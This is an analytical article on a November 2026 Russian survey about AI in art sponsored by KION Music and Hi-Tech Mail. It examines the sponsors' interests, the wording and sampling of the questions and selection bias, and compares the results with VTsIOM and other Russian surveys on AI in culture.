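# The November 2026 Russian survey on AI in art

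## Who ran the survey, and the dispute behind it

In November 2026 the Russian music-streaming service KION Music and the technology site Hi-Tech Mail published a joint survey on artificial intelligence (AI) in the arts. Fifty-nine percent of respondents said people in creative professions should not use AI in their work. Respondents also answered questions about whether people can tell AI music from songs by human performers, and whether they would pay more for works made without AI.

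The results came out through the trade press. Sostav, a Russian site on advertising and media, had the sponsors' report when it published *59% опрошенных россиян выступают против использования ИИ в искусстве* (2026) on 10 November. The IT news site CNews published *Более половины россиян против применения ИИ в искусстве* (2026) the next morning, crediting the information to representatives of MTS, the telecoms group that owns KION Music. Both articles therefore rely on the sponsors, and neither independently confirms the other. Sostav's headline refers to 59% of "surveyed Russians", but CNews' headline and Sostav's own opening paragraph refer to "more than half of Russians". Whether the result also holds for the country depends on who was surveyed.

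### The two sponsors

KION Music, which CNews also lists as MTS Music, is one of several entertainment businesses that MTS runs through a holding, ON Media. According to Sostav.ru's *Выручка «ON Медиа» во втором квартале выросла на 12,6%* (2026), the holding had revenue of 6.9 billion roubles in the second quarter of 2026, 12.6% more than a year earlier. Its online cinema, KION, had 15.9 million users. The holding reported that the music service's active audience grew 12% but did not give its size.

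The research company ROMIR surveyed residents of large Russian cities in 2025 and reported in *85% of Russian City Dwellers Use Music Streaming Services* that 10% of streaming users used MTS Music, while 59% used Yandex Music and 52% used VK Music. The shares total more than 100% because many people use more than one service. KION Music is thus a small competitor in a market dominated by two services, and it has reason to look for ways to stand out.

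Hi-Tech Mail is a media project of VK, the internet group that owns the VK social network and the Mail.ru portal. VK also owns VK Music, the second of those dominant services (VK, 2024), so the survey brought together two groups that compete for the same listeners. Joint surveys on AI are not unusual for the Mail projects. Five days before Sostav's article, Карпенко (2026), in *Почти половина россиян против применения ИИ в переписке в соцсетях*, reported one by Nauka Mail, a science project, and the social network Odnoklassniki on whether people should let AI write their private messages.

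### AI tracks in the charts

By the time of the survey, Russian musicians had been arguing for months about AI tracks, recordings whose music or vocals are wholly or mainly AI-generated. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) described how such songs had already topped charts abroad in 2025 and made many listeners and musicians uneasy. Российская газета's *Zivert, Icegergert и сгенерированные ИИ "артисты"* (2026) reported that in the first half of 2026 they entered the Russian half-year top ten of TopHit, a portal that counts online plays, for the first time, though a human performer still held first place.

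Musicians disagreed about AI. In early July the singer MONA, who considers AI a useful but risky tool, proposed compulsory labelling of AI tracks, according to МУЗ-ТВ's *MONA поддержала введение маркировки для ИИ-треков в музыкальных чартах*. Later that month the lead singer of the band Pizza went further, saying that developers should pay musicians whose songs they use for training, according to Москва 24's *Солист "Пиццы" предложил платить музыкантам за обучение ИИ на их песнях* (2026). He does not use AI in his own music and dislikes its spread in creative work. The duo Filatov & Karas were more relaxed, calling AI in music a fun toy in МУЗ-ТВ's *Анатолий Кучерена о ИИ музыкантах*. They had deliberately made one release without AI, but said the decision applied only to that track.

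These positions address different complaints. One is about honesty, because listeners may not know what they are hearing, and labelling would partly address this. Another is about money, since a generator trained on a band's songs can produce recordings that compete with the band, which labelling would not prevent. A third is that an AI track in the charts leaves one fewer place for a performer, and a chart place brings attention and further plays.

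### The Real Chart

KION Music responded to this last complaint on 5 August 2026 by launching the "Real Chart" (in Russian, "Настоящий чарт"), a list of the most popular singles that leaves out songs made entirely with AI. It put the chart on the front page of its site and app and presented it as the first of its kind in Russia. InterMedia's *В России запустили первый музыкальный чарт без ИИ-треков* (2026) gives the fullest account. Detection software screens the catalogue for fully generated songs, the service's music editors decide disputed cases, and the list changes daily. Listeners can still open the old chart, which includes AI tracks.

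Despite its name, the chart excludes only songs that AI generated from start to finish. Artists may use AI as an aid and keep their place in the list, as Козлова (2026) also says in *Первый в России*. "Real" here means that a person did a substantial part of the work, and the editors decide what counts as substantial.

The company said it launched the chart because the number of fully AI-generated tracks had been growing since late 2025. By its own figure, these tracks filled about 30% of the charts, where they competed with performers who use traditional methods, and people in the industry were arguing about them. The service's director, Danila Konstantinov, described the chart as a reaction to the continuing spread of AI tools into everyday life and said it was not a call for a boycott. All of this is the company's account. CNews' *В России запустили музыкальный чарт без ИИ-треков* (2026)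 credits MTS for the news, and much of its text matches InterMedia's word for word, which suggests that both outlets printed the same press release.

The dispute continued after the survey, and in late November Dmitry Shatunov, a member of the State Duma's committee on digital development and AI, proposed separate charts for AI tracks so that services could label them as AI-made and keep them out of recommendations. According to Вести.ru's *В Госдуме предложили создать отдельные музыкальные чарты для треков от ИИ* (2026), his grounds were fair competition and the listener's right to make an informed choice. KION Music had done the reverse, creating a separate chart that excluded only fully generated songs and leaving its general chart mixed.

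### What KION Music stood to gain

A company that offers an AI-free chart stands to benefit from a survey finding that the public does not want AI in art. The survey cannot have prompted the chart, which came three months earlier, but it could make the decision to offer one look right afterwards and put the service's name in the news.

The timing fits a wider commercial plan. Two days after Sostav's article, KION Music launched the "Fanzone", a section of its app where listeners complete tasks that an artist sets and can receive an autograph, merchandise or an invitation to a concert in return. CNews' *«Кион Музыка» запускает первую в России фандом-инфраструктуру для музыкальной индустрии* (2026) presents this as a change of business model. Konstantinov, in Sostav.ru's *«Кион Музыка» запустила «Фанзону»* (2026), said that the service did not plan to charge artists or listeners for the section,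 and that one aim was to have users open the app more often. The rest of the holding earns money from living performers too. Sostav.ru reports that ON Media's two ticket agencies sold 7.9 billion roubles' worth of tickets in the second quarter, more than half of it for concerts, and that its record label was signing new artists. Fans can meet a singer in person, and they cannot meet a piece of software. (The advantage is not complete, since some of the AI "performers" in the TopHit ranking have fan clubs of their own, as Российская газета noted.)

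But the MTS group does not simply benefit from hostility to AI, because it also sells AI. Its subsidiary MTS AI, together with the Agency for Creative Industries, surveyed 568 entrepreneurs and specialists in creative fields, some of them MTS AI's own clients. MTS AI's undated *Использование ИИ в креативных индустриях* reports that 43% used AI regularly, 30.6% used it rarely, and only 8.1% did not use it at all. Two parts of one group have thus each published a survey that suits what they sell. The results do not contradict each other, since one survey concerns what people in creative work do and the other concerns what respondents think those people should do. Still, interpreting either result depends on knowing who answered.

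None of this makes the 59% false, because a sponsor with a stake in the result can still put a fair question to a fair sample. The sponsors also published the finding that most respondents would not pay extra for works made without AI, which is unwelcome news for a business built around human artists. That counts somewhat against the suspicion that they released only results that suited them, but it doesn't show how they found their respondents or worded the questions.

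### Terms the figures depend on

Generative AI is software trained on existing works to produce text, images, sound or video on request. In music, a user can type a description of a song and get back a finished recording with vocals, which is a fully generated work. A singer can also use software for much smaller tasks, such as cleaning up a noisy recording, or ask it for a rhyme and write the rest alone. The results are AI-assisted works. Uses range widely between these two.

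People often answer differently when asked separately about AI assistance and full AI generation. Muse Group, which makes music software, surveyed 1,200 musicians who use its products. Its report, *Do Musicians Really Hate AI?*, found that 78% were open to AI tools, but 82% did not want AI to generate their music. The survey on private messages shows a similar spread. Карпенко reported that 47% of respondents wanted people to write every message without AI, 34% would let AI correct mistakes and improve the text, and 10% would accept a fully generated message if the sender reviewed it first.

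The 59% result does not distinguish between degrees of AI use. As published, it is about whether creative professionals should use AI tools in their work, which covers both the noisy recording and the song from a one-line request. KION Music's chart accepts the first and rejects the second, so someone who fully agreed with the chart's rule could have answered either way, depending on which use came to mind. Read literally, the 59% hold a stricter view than the sponsor.

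Labelling means marking a work so that the audience can see AI made it or helped make it. A label leaves the song where it is and lets the listener decide, whereas the Real Chart's filter takes the song off the list. A person can want labels without wanting AI music to disappear, so support for labelling should not be added to the opposition that the 59% measures.

How well a survey represents a country depends mainly on how its respondents were selected. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for example because the pollster dials random telephone numbers. An opt-in survey takes whoever chooses to answer. The media company Rambler&Co ran an opt-in survey on its own sites from 23 to 29 October 2026, and more than 2,000 internet users filled it in, according to the business daily Kommersant (Коммерсантъ, *Rambler&Co*, 2026). About 37% said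 they would not read a news outlet if AI wrote all its texts.

The margin of error is how far chance alone can push a result from a simple random sample up or down. At the usual 95% level it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of respondents. For 37% of 2,000 people, that is about two percentage points either way. A margin calculated this way would mean little for the Rambler&Co figures, because the formula assumes that respondents were selected at random, and the people in this survey chose to take part.

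Self-selection can greatly distort a survey's results. If a country is evenly divided over AI in art and a website questionnaire reaches 100 opponents and 100 other people, 15 opponents might answer, because they feel more strongly, and only 10 of the others. The survey would then show 60% opposition when the true figure is 50%. Reaching ten times as many people would give 150 answers against 100, which is still 60%. A larger opt-in survey has less random error, but it can be just as biased. Pollsters can reduce the bias by giving more weight to groups who answered too rarely, such as older or rural people. This helps only to the extent that opinion varies with age and place, and it cannot correct for annoyed people being more likely to respond.

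The last term is stated preference, which means what people say they like, would do or would pay, as distinct from what they do. In KION Music's survey, 37% of the respondents said they would pay more for works made without AI (by coincidence the same share as in the Rambler&Co result), but they did not have to pay anything. Such answers are easy to give and tend to overstate what people will do, particularly when one answer sounds more cultured than the other. Counts of plays, like TopHit's, record what people actually do, but a listener who does not know that AI made a song expresses no opinion about AI by playing it.

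## What respondents said, and how far the figures can be trusted

KION Music and Hi-Tech Mail published answers on eight subjects. Sostav.ru gives the fullest account. The table below adds the total for each list of answers, which helps identify the type of question asked.

| Subject | Published answers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether people in creative professions should use AI in their works | Should not: 59% | Only this answer published |
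| Effect of AI on society's cultural level | Lowers it: 60%; depends on how far AI spreads in art: 28%; no such threat: 12% | 100% |
| Fields where AI is acceptable | Architecture 33%; film 32%; music 25%; visual art 18%; literature 11%; theatre 10% | 129% |
| Telling AI music from songs by human performers | Always: 28%; only now and then: 46%; notice no difference: 26% | 100% |
| Listening to AI tracks | Listen: 23%; have none in their playlists: 77% | 100% |
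| Genres in which respondents would not listen to an AI performance | Classical 22%; author's song 15%; chanson 12%; rock 11%; jazz 9.2%; punk 9.2%; blues 9% | 87.4% |
| Paying more for works made without AI | Would: 37%; would not: 63% | 100% |
| Setting AI content apart in some way | Necessary: 93% | Only this answer published |

"Author's song" is the Russian term for songs that poets write and perform themselves, usually with a guitar. In Russia, "chanson" means urban ballads, many of them about crime and prison.

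### What the 59% objected to

The sponsors published only one answer to the question about creative professionals. The other 41% may have thought that artists should use AI or could use it for some tasks, or they may have had no opinion. If all 41% approved of AI, opponents outnumbered supporters by less than three to two. If half of them approved and half were undecided, the ratio was nearly three to one.

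Sostav and CNews both ran headlines about opposition to AI in art, but the answer they report concerns only what people in creative professions should do in their own works. A respondent could think professionals should not use AI and still have no objection to an amateur who generates a song for a friend's birthday. The Russian phrase, "не следует", means roughly "ought not to", which is milder than "must not", so agreeing with it does not amount to calling for a ban. Some respondents may have meant it as a moral judgement, for instance that a singer who uses AI deceives the audience. Others may have meant it as practical advice, because they think AI makes songs worse, and they could change their minds as the software improves.

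Even this reading depends on a paraphrase. Sostav refers to AI "technologies" and CNews to AI "tools", so at most one of them can be quoting the questionnaire. CNews writes in its opening paragraph that the 59% oppose neural networks "in the creative process", without mentioning professionals.

The question about culture looks unbalanced. Going by the published answers, respondents could say that AI lowers society's cultural level, that the effect depends on how far it spreads, or that they see no such threat. If those were the only options, nobody could say that AI raises the cultural level, and someone who thinks it gives more people the means to make art had to choose the same answer as someone who thinks it makes no difference. A neutral question would have offered a rise, a fall and no change. The 60% is also not independent confirmation of the 59%, because the two add up to 119% and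 so at least 19% of respondents must be in both groups. The overlap is probably much larger, but the sponsors published no cross-tabulation.

### Fields and genres

Respondents could evidently choose more than one field, since the shares total 129%. It is less clear whether they could also choose "none of these". If they could, and all of the 59% who said artists should not use AI did so, the other 41% would have chosen an average of about three fields each. If everyone had to pick at least one field, the average would be 1.3, and every respondent who said artists should not use AI would also have accepted it in some art. The published figures are compatible with both, so the share who accept AI in at least one field could be anywhere from 33%, the figure for architecture alone, to 100%.

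An unticked box is also weaker evidence of rejection than an explicit no. People tend to tick the clearest cases on a list and skip the rest, so they tick fewer items than they would accept if an interviewer asked about each one. Three quarters of respondents did not choose music, but they do not necessarily all reject AI in music. At least 16% left music out without having said that creative professionals should avoid AI. Some of them may object to AI in music in particular, while others may accept it but not have ticked it.

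The order of the fields is more informative than the percentages. Respondents chose architecture and film about three times as often as literature and theatre. The sponsors published no reasons for the gap, but it may exist because architects and film studios have worked with computers for decades, whereas many people value a novel or a stage performance as one person's expression. Architecture's one-point lead over film is too small to mean anything.

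The genre results are easier to misread. If 22% would not listen to an AI performance of classical music, it is tempting to conclude that the other 78% would. That hardly fits with the rest of the survey, in which only 23% listen to AI tracks at all. A likelier explanation is that respondents could name only one genre, perhaps the one in which an AI performance would bother them most. The seven published shares total 87.4%, which would leave 12.6% for other genres and for people with no objection. In that case the 22% means only that respondents named classical music most often, and someone who dislikes AI in every genre would still appear under just one. (This is an inference from the totals. A question that allowed several answers could produce the same figures if most people ticked little or nothing.)

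If respondents could choose only one genre, that would also help explain the low figures for jazz and blues, because people who never listen to blues have little reason to name it. The ranking may therefore partly reflect which genres respondents care about. Pop, hip-hop and electronic music are missing from the published list, so either few people named them or the questionnaire left them out. The question was also about performance, and a Tchaikovsky symphony performed by AI still has a human composer, unlike a fully generated song.

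### Recognising, playing and paying for music

The 28% who say they always recognise AI music were judging their own ability, and only a listening test could check whether they are right. CNews reports in its opening paragraph that half of respondents have difficulty. The share is 72% if it includes everyone who can't always tell, both those who can tell only occasionally and those who notice no difference.

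Respondents to an earlier survey by Hi-Tech Mail and VK's advertising business sounded more confident. According to CNews' *Опрос Hi-Tech Mail и «VK Рекламы»* (2026), more than half thought they could recognise AI-made advertising. AI-made advertising may be easier to recognise than AI-made music. The answer options could also explain the difference. If respondents could say only yes or no, those who can sometimes tell had to pick one.

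The 77% figure for people with no AI tracks in their playlists is best read as the share who have not knowingly saved any, because people cannot report tracks they fail to recognise. If the same people answered the questions about playlists and about recognising AI music, those who claim always to recognise it make up at most 28 of the 77 points. At least 49% of all respondents therefore said they had no AI tracks in their playlists and also admitted that they might miss one. The figure also does not show how many people listen to AI music, since a person can hear a track in a chart or among recommendations without saving it.

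CNews also says in its opening paragraph that 93% want AI content set apart because AI tracks are hard to recognise. The published results include no question about reasons, and this reason cannot be right for some respondents. The 93% who want AI content set apart and the 28% who say they always recognise AI music add up to 121%, so at least 21% of respondents belong to both groups. That is three quarters of the 28%, who by their own account don't need a label to recognise an AI song. They may want labels for other listeners' sake, or because they think artists should be open about their methods.

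Fifty-nine percent said creative professionals should not use AI, and 63% would not pay more for works made without it, so at least 22% of respondents, more than a third of the opponents, gave both answers. The two answers can be consistent. A listener may think that a subscription already pays for music made by people, and that an AI track should cost less. The published question also doesn't specify a price. "More" could mean ten roubles a month or double the subscription, and some people would accept the first and refuse the second.

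### What the sponsors did not publish

Sostav's article does not give the number of respondents, the survey dates, the wording of the questions or how the sponsors found respondents. MTS and Hi-Tech Mail do not seem to have made these details public elsewhere. Коммерсантъ gave the place, dates and number of participants for the Rambler&Co survey in two sentences, so lack of space does not explain Sostav's omission.

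The dates matter because, if KION Music questioned its own users after it launched the Real Chart in August, some of them had already seen the company present human-made music as the real kind.

How far the figures can be trusted depends mostly on how the sponsors found respondents. One sponsor runs an app and the other a website, so they may have surveyed their own users, which would have been the cheapest method, but this is only a guess. They could also have hired a panel company, which keeps a pool of people who answer surveys for small rewards. A careful panel survey with quotas for age, sex and region would deserve more trust than a form on a website.

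If the sponsors did question their own users, the direction of the bias is hard to predict. Readers of a technology site probably know AI tools better than most Russians and may like them more. Subscribers to a music service may feel closer to performers. Both groups are online, so the sample would miss people who rarely use the internet, who are disproportionately old. The overall figure would also depend on how many answers each sponsor collected. In an invented example where 80% of the music listeners and 45% of the technology readers objected to AI, a sample with 40% listeners would give 59%, and a sample with 20% listeners would give 52%.

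The sponsors also published no breakdown by age, sex, region or occupation, so readers cannot tell whether opposition was spread evenly or came mainly from one group, or whether any respondents were artists.

### Chance and selection

Chance is the smaller problem, because if the sample was random, the missing sample size hardly affects the claim that a majority objected. With a random sample of 1,000 people, for example, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41/1000), or about 3 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 56% and 62%. With 200 people the margin would be about 7 points and the whole range would still be above 50%, as it would with a random sample of only about 115.

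Selection can distort the figures far more. Suppose that 10,000 people see the questionnaire and that 42% of them, or 4,200, think creative professionals should not use AI. One in ten of these opponents fills in the form, compared with one in twenty of the other 5,800 people. The sponsors then receive 420 answers from opponents and 290 from everyone else, so opponents make up 59% of the answers but only 42% of the people who saw the questionnaire.

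If 100,000 people saw the same form, the calculated margin of error would fall from 3.6 points to 1.1, but the result would still be 59% and just as wrong.

The calculation can also be reversed to find the true share of opponents from their share of the answers, *p*. If opponents were *r* times as likely to answer as others, their true share is *p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)). For a *p* of 59%, an *r* of 1.44 brings the true share down to 50%. In a website survey, where few visitors respond, a small difference in response rates would be enough, such as 1.44% of opponents and 1% of other visitors filling in the form. If opponents were instead half as likely to answer as others, perhaps because they avoid technology sites, the true share would be 74%.

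There is no evidence that opponents were more or less likely than others to respond, but neither can be ruled out without knowing how the sponsors found people. The true share of opponents could plausibly be anywhere from well under half to about three quarters.

### Question wording and agreement bias

A badly worded question can produce misleading answers even with a perfect sample. One common cause is agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it says. They may want to be polite or finish quickly, or may never have thought about the subject. This bias could affect the 59% figure, because the result reads as if respondents were agreeing with a statement that creative professionals should not use AI in their works.

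Suppose, for illustration, that the questionnaire contained that statement and that 10% of respondents would agree with anything. The 59% would then consist of 49% who really object and 10% who merely agreed. If the sponsors had reversed the statement to say that creative professionals should be free to use AI, the 41% who disagreed before would have agreed, and so would the same 10%. The same people, with the same opinions, would have produced a 51% majority in favour of AI.

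Pollsters usually avoid this by putting both views in the question ("Some people think artists should not use AI in their works, others think they may; which is closer to your opinion?") or by giving each version of the statement to a random half of the sample and comparing the results. Without the questionnaire, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether they used either method.

None of the published results includes a "don't know" answer, and the answers on the cultural level of society, recognising AI music, listening and paying total 100% without one. Perhaps the form did not offer that option, so people with no view had to choose another answer. Or perhaps the sponsors removed these people and recalculated the percentages, which can change a result considerably. If a fifth of all respondents had no opinion about creative professionals and were excluded, 59% of the rest would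 be only 47% of everyone who took part.

The order of questions can also affect the answers. A person who has just considered whether AI lowers the cultural level of society may judge an artist who uses it more harshly than someone who has just considered whether AI helps film studios. Both articles report the result on creative professionals first, but that question may not have come first on the form.

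The Rambler&Co survey shows how much answers depend on the exact subject of a question. More than a third of its respondents rejected a news outlet written entirely by AI, but 56% supported further development of AI in the media with human control, as Коммерсантъ also reported. The KION Music result, as published, has no such qualification.

In an August survey, a majority of almost the same size appeared to take the opposite view. The book service Litres and the research agency Magram MR questioned more than 1,100 Russians, and according to CNews' *60% россиян положительно относятся к контенту, созданному ИИ* (2026), 60% had a positive attitude to AI-made content. Both results can be accurate, because a person can enjoy an AI-made picture online and still think that a professional painter should not produce one. But a reader who saw only the headlines would conclude that Russian opinion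 had reversed in three months.

### Which results would survive a skewed sample

Some of the published majorities are much less vulnerable to selection bias than others. The table below applies the formula for selection to each. The middle column gives the true share if people with the majority view had been twice as likely to answer as everyone else. The last column shows how much more likely they would have to have been for the true share to fall to half.

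| Majority result | True share if they were twice as likely to answer | How many times likelier for the true share to be 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creative professionals should not use AI: 59% | 42% | 1.4 |
| AI lowers society's cultural level: 60% | 43% | 1.5 |
| Would not pay more for works made without AI: 63% | 46% | 1.7 |
| Cannot always recognise AI music: 72% | 56% | 2.6 |
| Have no AI tracks in their playlists: 77% | 63% | 3.3 |
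| AI content should be set apart in some way: 93% | 87% | 13 |

The headline result is the most fragile of the six, and the result on marking AI content is by far the strongest. In the survey, 93% of respondents wanted AI content set apart. If the people the sponsors could reach were actually evenly split, those who wanted this would have to have been 13 times as likely to answer as those who didn't. It is hard to imagine a recruitment method that would do this by accident, so most of the people the sponsors could reach very probably do want some kind of marking.

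The 93% result doesn't show what kind of labelling respondents want, because it covers anyone who wants AI content set apart "in some way". That could mean a small icon, a line in the credits or a separate section of the app, and it could apply only to fully generated songs or to every use of AI. The sponsors may also have added up several answers to reach the total. Luminate's *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used* (2026) cites figures from Hub Entertainment Research, a media research firm, in which 93% of US consumers also thought viewers should be informed if companies use AI to make a television show or film, but only 72% thought companies should always disclose any use. If Russian respondents are similarly divided, a rule that required a label for every use of AI would have less support than the 93% suggests.

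The 37% result on payment is uncertain, but it is more likely to be too high than too low. If the sample contained too many opponents of AI, it probably also contained too many people who would pay to avoid it. People also tend to overstate what they would pay. The figure could be too low if, for instance, the respondents were unusually short of money, but this seems less likely. A company that planned to charge extra for human-made music should therefore expect fewer buyers than the survey suggests.

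Comparisons between fields are also more reliable than the percentages. A sample with too many opponents would lower the figures for all six fields, but it would change their order only if opponents ranked the fields differently from other people. The threefold gap between architecture and literature is therefore more likely to hold outside the sample than the 33% or the 11%.

The survey could become more useful if the sponsors repeated it. Suppose they asked the same questions next year, recruited respondents in the same way, and found that the share opposed to AI had fallen from 59% to 45%. If both samples were reasonably large and had the same bias, the fall would probably reflect a real change of opinion among the sponsors' users, even if neither percentage was right for Russia as a whole.

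## Other Russian surveys on AI in culture

On 3 July 2026, four months before KION Music and Hi-Tech Mail published their results, the state-owned Russian Public Opinion Research Center (VTsIOM) surveyed 1,600 adults across Russia about AI by telephone. The news agency РИА Новости reported the survey in *Опрос показал, сколько россиян считают необходимым маркировать ИИ-контент* (2026), giving a margin of error of at most 2.5 percentage points.

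Telephone surveys also miss people, since many hang up on strangers. But they usually do so before hearing the topic, so their refusal has little to do with AI. VTsIOM's figures are therefore a better guide to national opinion than those from an opt-in survey, although VTsIOM did not ask KION Music's question.

### Where Russians would accept AI

VTsIOM asked about AI in life as a whole for its report *Этика искусственного интеллекта* (2026). It found that 67% of respondents thought people should use AI only in some spheres, 19% wanted it used everywhere and 9% opposed its use altogether. The figures were almost the same in 2023, at 67%, 18% and 11%. The two-point fall in opposition could be chance if the 2023 sample was about as large as the 2026 one.

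Too few Russians reject AI altogether for a general dislike of it to explain a majority against AI in art. If 59% of all Russians thought creative professionals should not use AI, at most 9% of Russians could be people who reject AI everywhere, and at most another 5% could be people who gave VTsIOM none of the three answers. At least 45% would have to accept AI in some spheres but object specifically to its use in creative work. A person could, for example, welcome AI in a hospital or a tax office and not want it in a novel.

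Support for using AI everywhere was above average among men (24%), which implies about 15% among women. It was 27–29% among millennials, who are roughly in their late twenties to mid-forties. A survey that included too many men of that age would overstate Russians' enthusiasm.

VTsIOM also found that 77% considered it necessary to mark products, images and decisions made with AI, up from 73% in 2024 and 69% in 2023. With samples of 1,600, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than three points between two surveys, so the eight-point rise since 2023 is very probably real and the four-point rise since 2024 probably is too. Support for labels grew while opposition to AI stayed flat or fell slightly, which suggests that wanting less AI is not people's main reason for wanting labels.

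Two other results bear on art more directly. Asked who should own the copyright in what AI produces, 22% chose the user and 19% the developers, while 41% thought AI products should not have copyright at all, the same share as chose either owner. And 82% said people should use AI only as a helper that suggests options, with a person making the decision. A songwriter who asks a program for ten rhymes and picks one is using AI this way, but someone who types a request and publishes whatever comes out arguably isn't, since their only decision about the result is to publish it.

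But the reasons behind that 82% may not carry over to art. Oleg Mavrin, an expert at VTsIOM, told Российская газета that most people insist on a human having the final say where mistakes are especially harmful. A bad song does little harm, so if people also want a human in charge of songwriting, it is probably because they value the human contribution for its own sake. VTsIOM had tested a similar idea a month earlier.

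### VTsIOM's survey on music

In June 2026 VTsIOM published a survey on the role of music in Russians' lives, *Музыка, которая объединяет* (2026), as part of the St Petersburg International Economic Forum. It found that 48% thought only people should create songs, while 46% accepted songs created with the help of AI. This is the closest thing to a national check on the KION Music result. In a random sample of 1,600, the size of the July survey, a two-point lead could easily be due to chance, and a lead would have to be about five points to be meaningful.

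Sixty-five percent of respondents believed that only a human being can truly convey important meanings and values through music. Only 48% wanted songs to come from people alone, so at least 17% doubted that AI could convey important meanings but did not want to keep it out of songwriting. They may think that many songs do not need to convey such meanings, or that a human songwriter supplies the meaning and AI can help with the rest.

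The phrase for accepting AI songs, "с помощью ИИ", is also ambiguous. It can mean "with the help of AI", which suggests a human author using a tool, or "by means of AI", which could include a fully generated track. The 46% therefore probably includes people who would accept an AI-assisted song but reject a fully generated one, so support for fully generated songs is likely lower.

The survey's focus on feeling and tradition may have pushed answers in the other direction. Respondents named soulfulness (26%) and values and meaning (19%) as the main features of Russian music, and 22% said they would like more kind and sincere songs. *Что россияне думают о роли музыки в их жизни* (Санкт-Петербургские ведомости, 2026) also reported that 47% sing with family or friends at the table or outdoors, most often folk songs. If interviewers asked about AI after these questions, thinking about singing with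 relatives may have made respondents less willing to let software write songs, and the 48% may be somewhat too high.

KION Music's figure of 59% is 11 points higher. The published KION Music results include no undecided answers, whereas about 6% of VTsIOM's respondents chose neither answer. Excluding those respondents raises VTsIOM's share who wanted only human songwriters to 51%. A modest skew in the sample would be enough to produce the remaining eight-point gap.

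Some of the difference could also come from the subject of the question, since VTsIOM asked about songs and KION Music asked about creative professionals in general. In the KION Music survey, more respondents chose music as a field where AI is acceptable than chose visual art, literature or theatre, so a question about all the arts may well attract more opposition than one about songs. Opposition may also have grown between June and November as AI tracks climbed the charts, but VTsIOM's general figures have been stable since 2023, which makes a large shift in five months less likely.

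### Company surveys

Companies that sell books, music, news and advertising have also surveyed Russians about AI. They chose the questions, and most of them would benefit from certain answers.

The most favourable result came from the August survey by Litres and Magram MR, in which 60% had a positive attitude to AI content. As CNews reported, the survey covered books, music, films and images that AI had created "wholly or partly", which would include both a film with a few generated backgrounds and a novel written entirely by AI. The 60% combines "completely" and "rather" positive answers. Litres sells electronic books and audiobooks, so it would benefit if customers accepted AI narration, covers and translations, which can lower its costs.

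In July, the music marketing bureau (Uni)verse surveyed residents of Moscow, St Petersburg and other Russian cities with more than a million people, where about a quarter of the country's population lives. Piter.tv's *Более 75% слушателей захотели знать о маркировке ИИ музыки* reported that more than 75% wanted music platforms to mark tracks made entirely with AI. Still, 43% saw no problem with AI music if it was well made and sounded good.

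These two results add up to more than 118%, so at least 18% of the respondents gave both answers. This means that at least two in five of the people who were happy with good AI music still wanted a label on it, as information much like the composer's name.

Only about a third approved of generating music with AI, while 43% did not mind the result if it was good, so some people apparently accept AI music without approving of how it is made. AI visuals had the most support, at 48%. This finding suits (Uni)verse and its clients, since a marketing bureau can use AI to make covers and clips more cheaply while still promoting human musicians, but it does not mean that (Uni)verse slanted the survey.

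Rambler&Co's October survey covered news, which involves professional writing but is not art. Коммерсантъ reported in its headline that 37% of respondents would not read an outlet written wholly by AI. In answer to the same question, 17% said they would be neutral, 14% would be surprised but consider it normal nowadays, and 11% would trust the outlet more. These three groups total 42%, so slightly more respondents could accept such an outlet than would refuse to read it.

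Trust also depended on the kind of text. About 27% would let AI write instructions and explanatory cards, 21% headlines and 20% sports news, but only 10% would trust it with breaking news from Russia and abroad. Since 63% said AI texts were free of spelling and punctuation mistakes, bad writing was not the main objection. Rambler&Co publishes news and could use these results to see where it could save on writers with the least risk of losing readers.

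In September Ведомости reported the strongest preference for human work in *Опрос: 77% россиян предпочитают рекламу без ИИ-контента* (2026). In that survey 77% preferred advertising without AI content, while 92% expected the amount of AI content in advertising to grow. The 77% doesn't necessarily show more hostility than KION Music's 59%, because a preference is weaker than an objection. Someone who slightly prefers a photograph of a real beach to a generated one counts towards the 77%, as does someone who finds AI adverts offensive. Viewers also don't pay for adverts, so they give up nothing by preferring the version that costs the advertiser more.

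Magram MR also worked with Nauka Mail and the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a university in Moscow, on a survey of AI in education. CNews' *Россияне не готовы платить за образовательные продукты, созданные на базе ИИ* (2026) reported in November that half of Russians use AI regularly but that people were unwilling to pay for AI-based educational products. In the KION Music survey, most respondents would not pay more for works made without AI. The two surveys cover different products, but they suggest that people who won't pay extra for human work aren't necessarily indifferent to it, since many people don't want to pay more for anything, whether a human or a program made it.

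### People in creative work

The KION Music question was about people in creative professions. The respondents in two other surveys worked in these professions themselves. Both are older than the public surveys, and neither has a representative sample.

MTS AI and the Agency for Creative Industries probably carried out their undated survey in early 2025, since respondents were already using the Chinese model DeepSeek, which became widely known that January. The survey therefore predates the arguments over AI tracks in the 2026 charts.

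Sixty-eight percent of respondents described AI's influence on their work as positive and 4% as negative. Forty percent expected it to raise their income, 29% expected no effect and 3% expected a loss. Fifty-eight percent thought AI could not replace specialists in their profession, 37% thought it could partly replace them, and 2% thought it could fully replace them.

These answers depend heavily on who took part. Of those who used AI regularly, 88% were positive, compared with 60% of occasional users and 22% of people who did not use it. Regular users were the largest group in the sample, which included participants in the agency's projects as well as MTS AI's clients. If creative workers in Russia were instead divided equally among the three groups, the same attitudes would give about 57% positive, not 68%. (The equal division is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true proportions.)

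The sample included 155 designers and 135 people in the visual and other arts, but only 13 people in music. One person's answer would shift a percentage for musicians by nearly eight points, so the survey cannot show whether singers agree with MONA, with Pizza's lead singer or with Filatov & Karas.

Fifty-three percent agreed to let AI learn from content they had made, 21% refused and 27% could not say. This may not conflict with the demand of Pizza's lead singer that developers pay for the songs they use, because the question did not mention money and a designer could agree to training on the assumption that payment would follow. Those who avoided AI mostly gave practical reasons. Fifty-three percent of them doubted the quality of its output and 28% preferred traditional methods, while 16% cited ethical or legal grounds. If ordinary Russians think the same way, part of the opposition to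 AI in art could fade as the software improves.

MTS AI's summary gives 92% as the share who plan to expand their use of AI, but only 410 people answered that question. The 379 who said yes are 67% of the whole sample. The summary and the tables also give different figures for the use of several tools, including DeepSeek (29% in the summary and 50% in the table).

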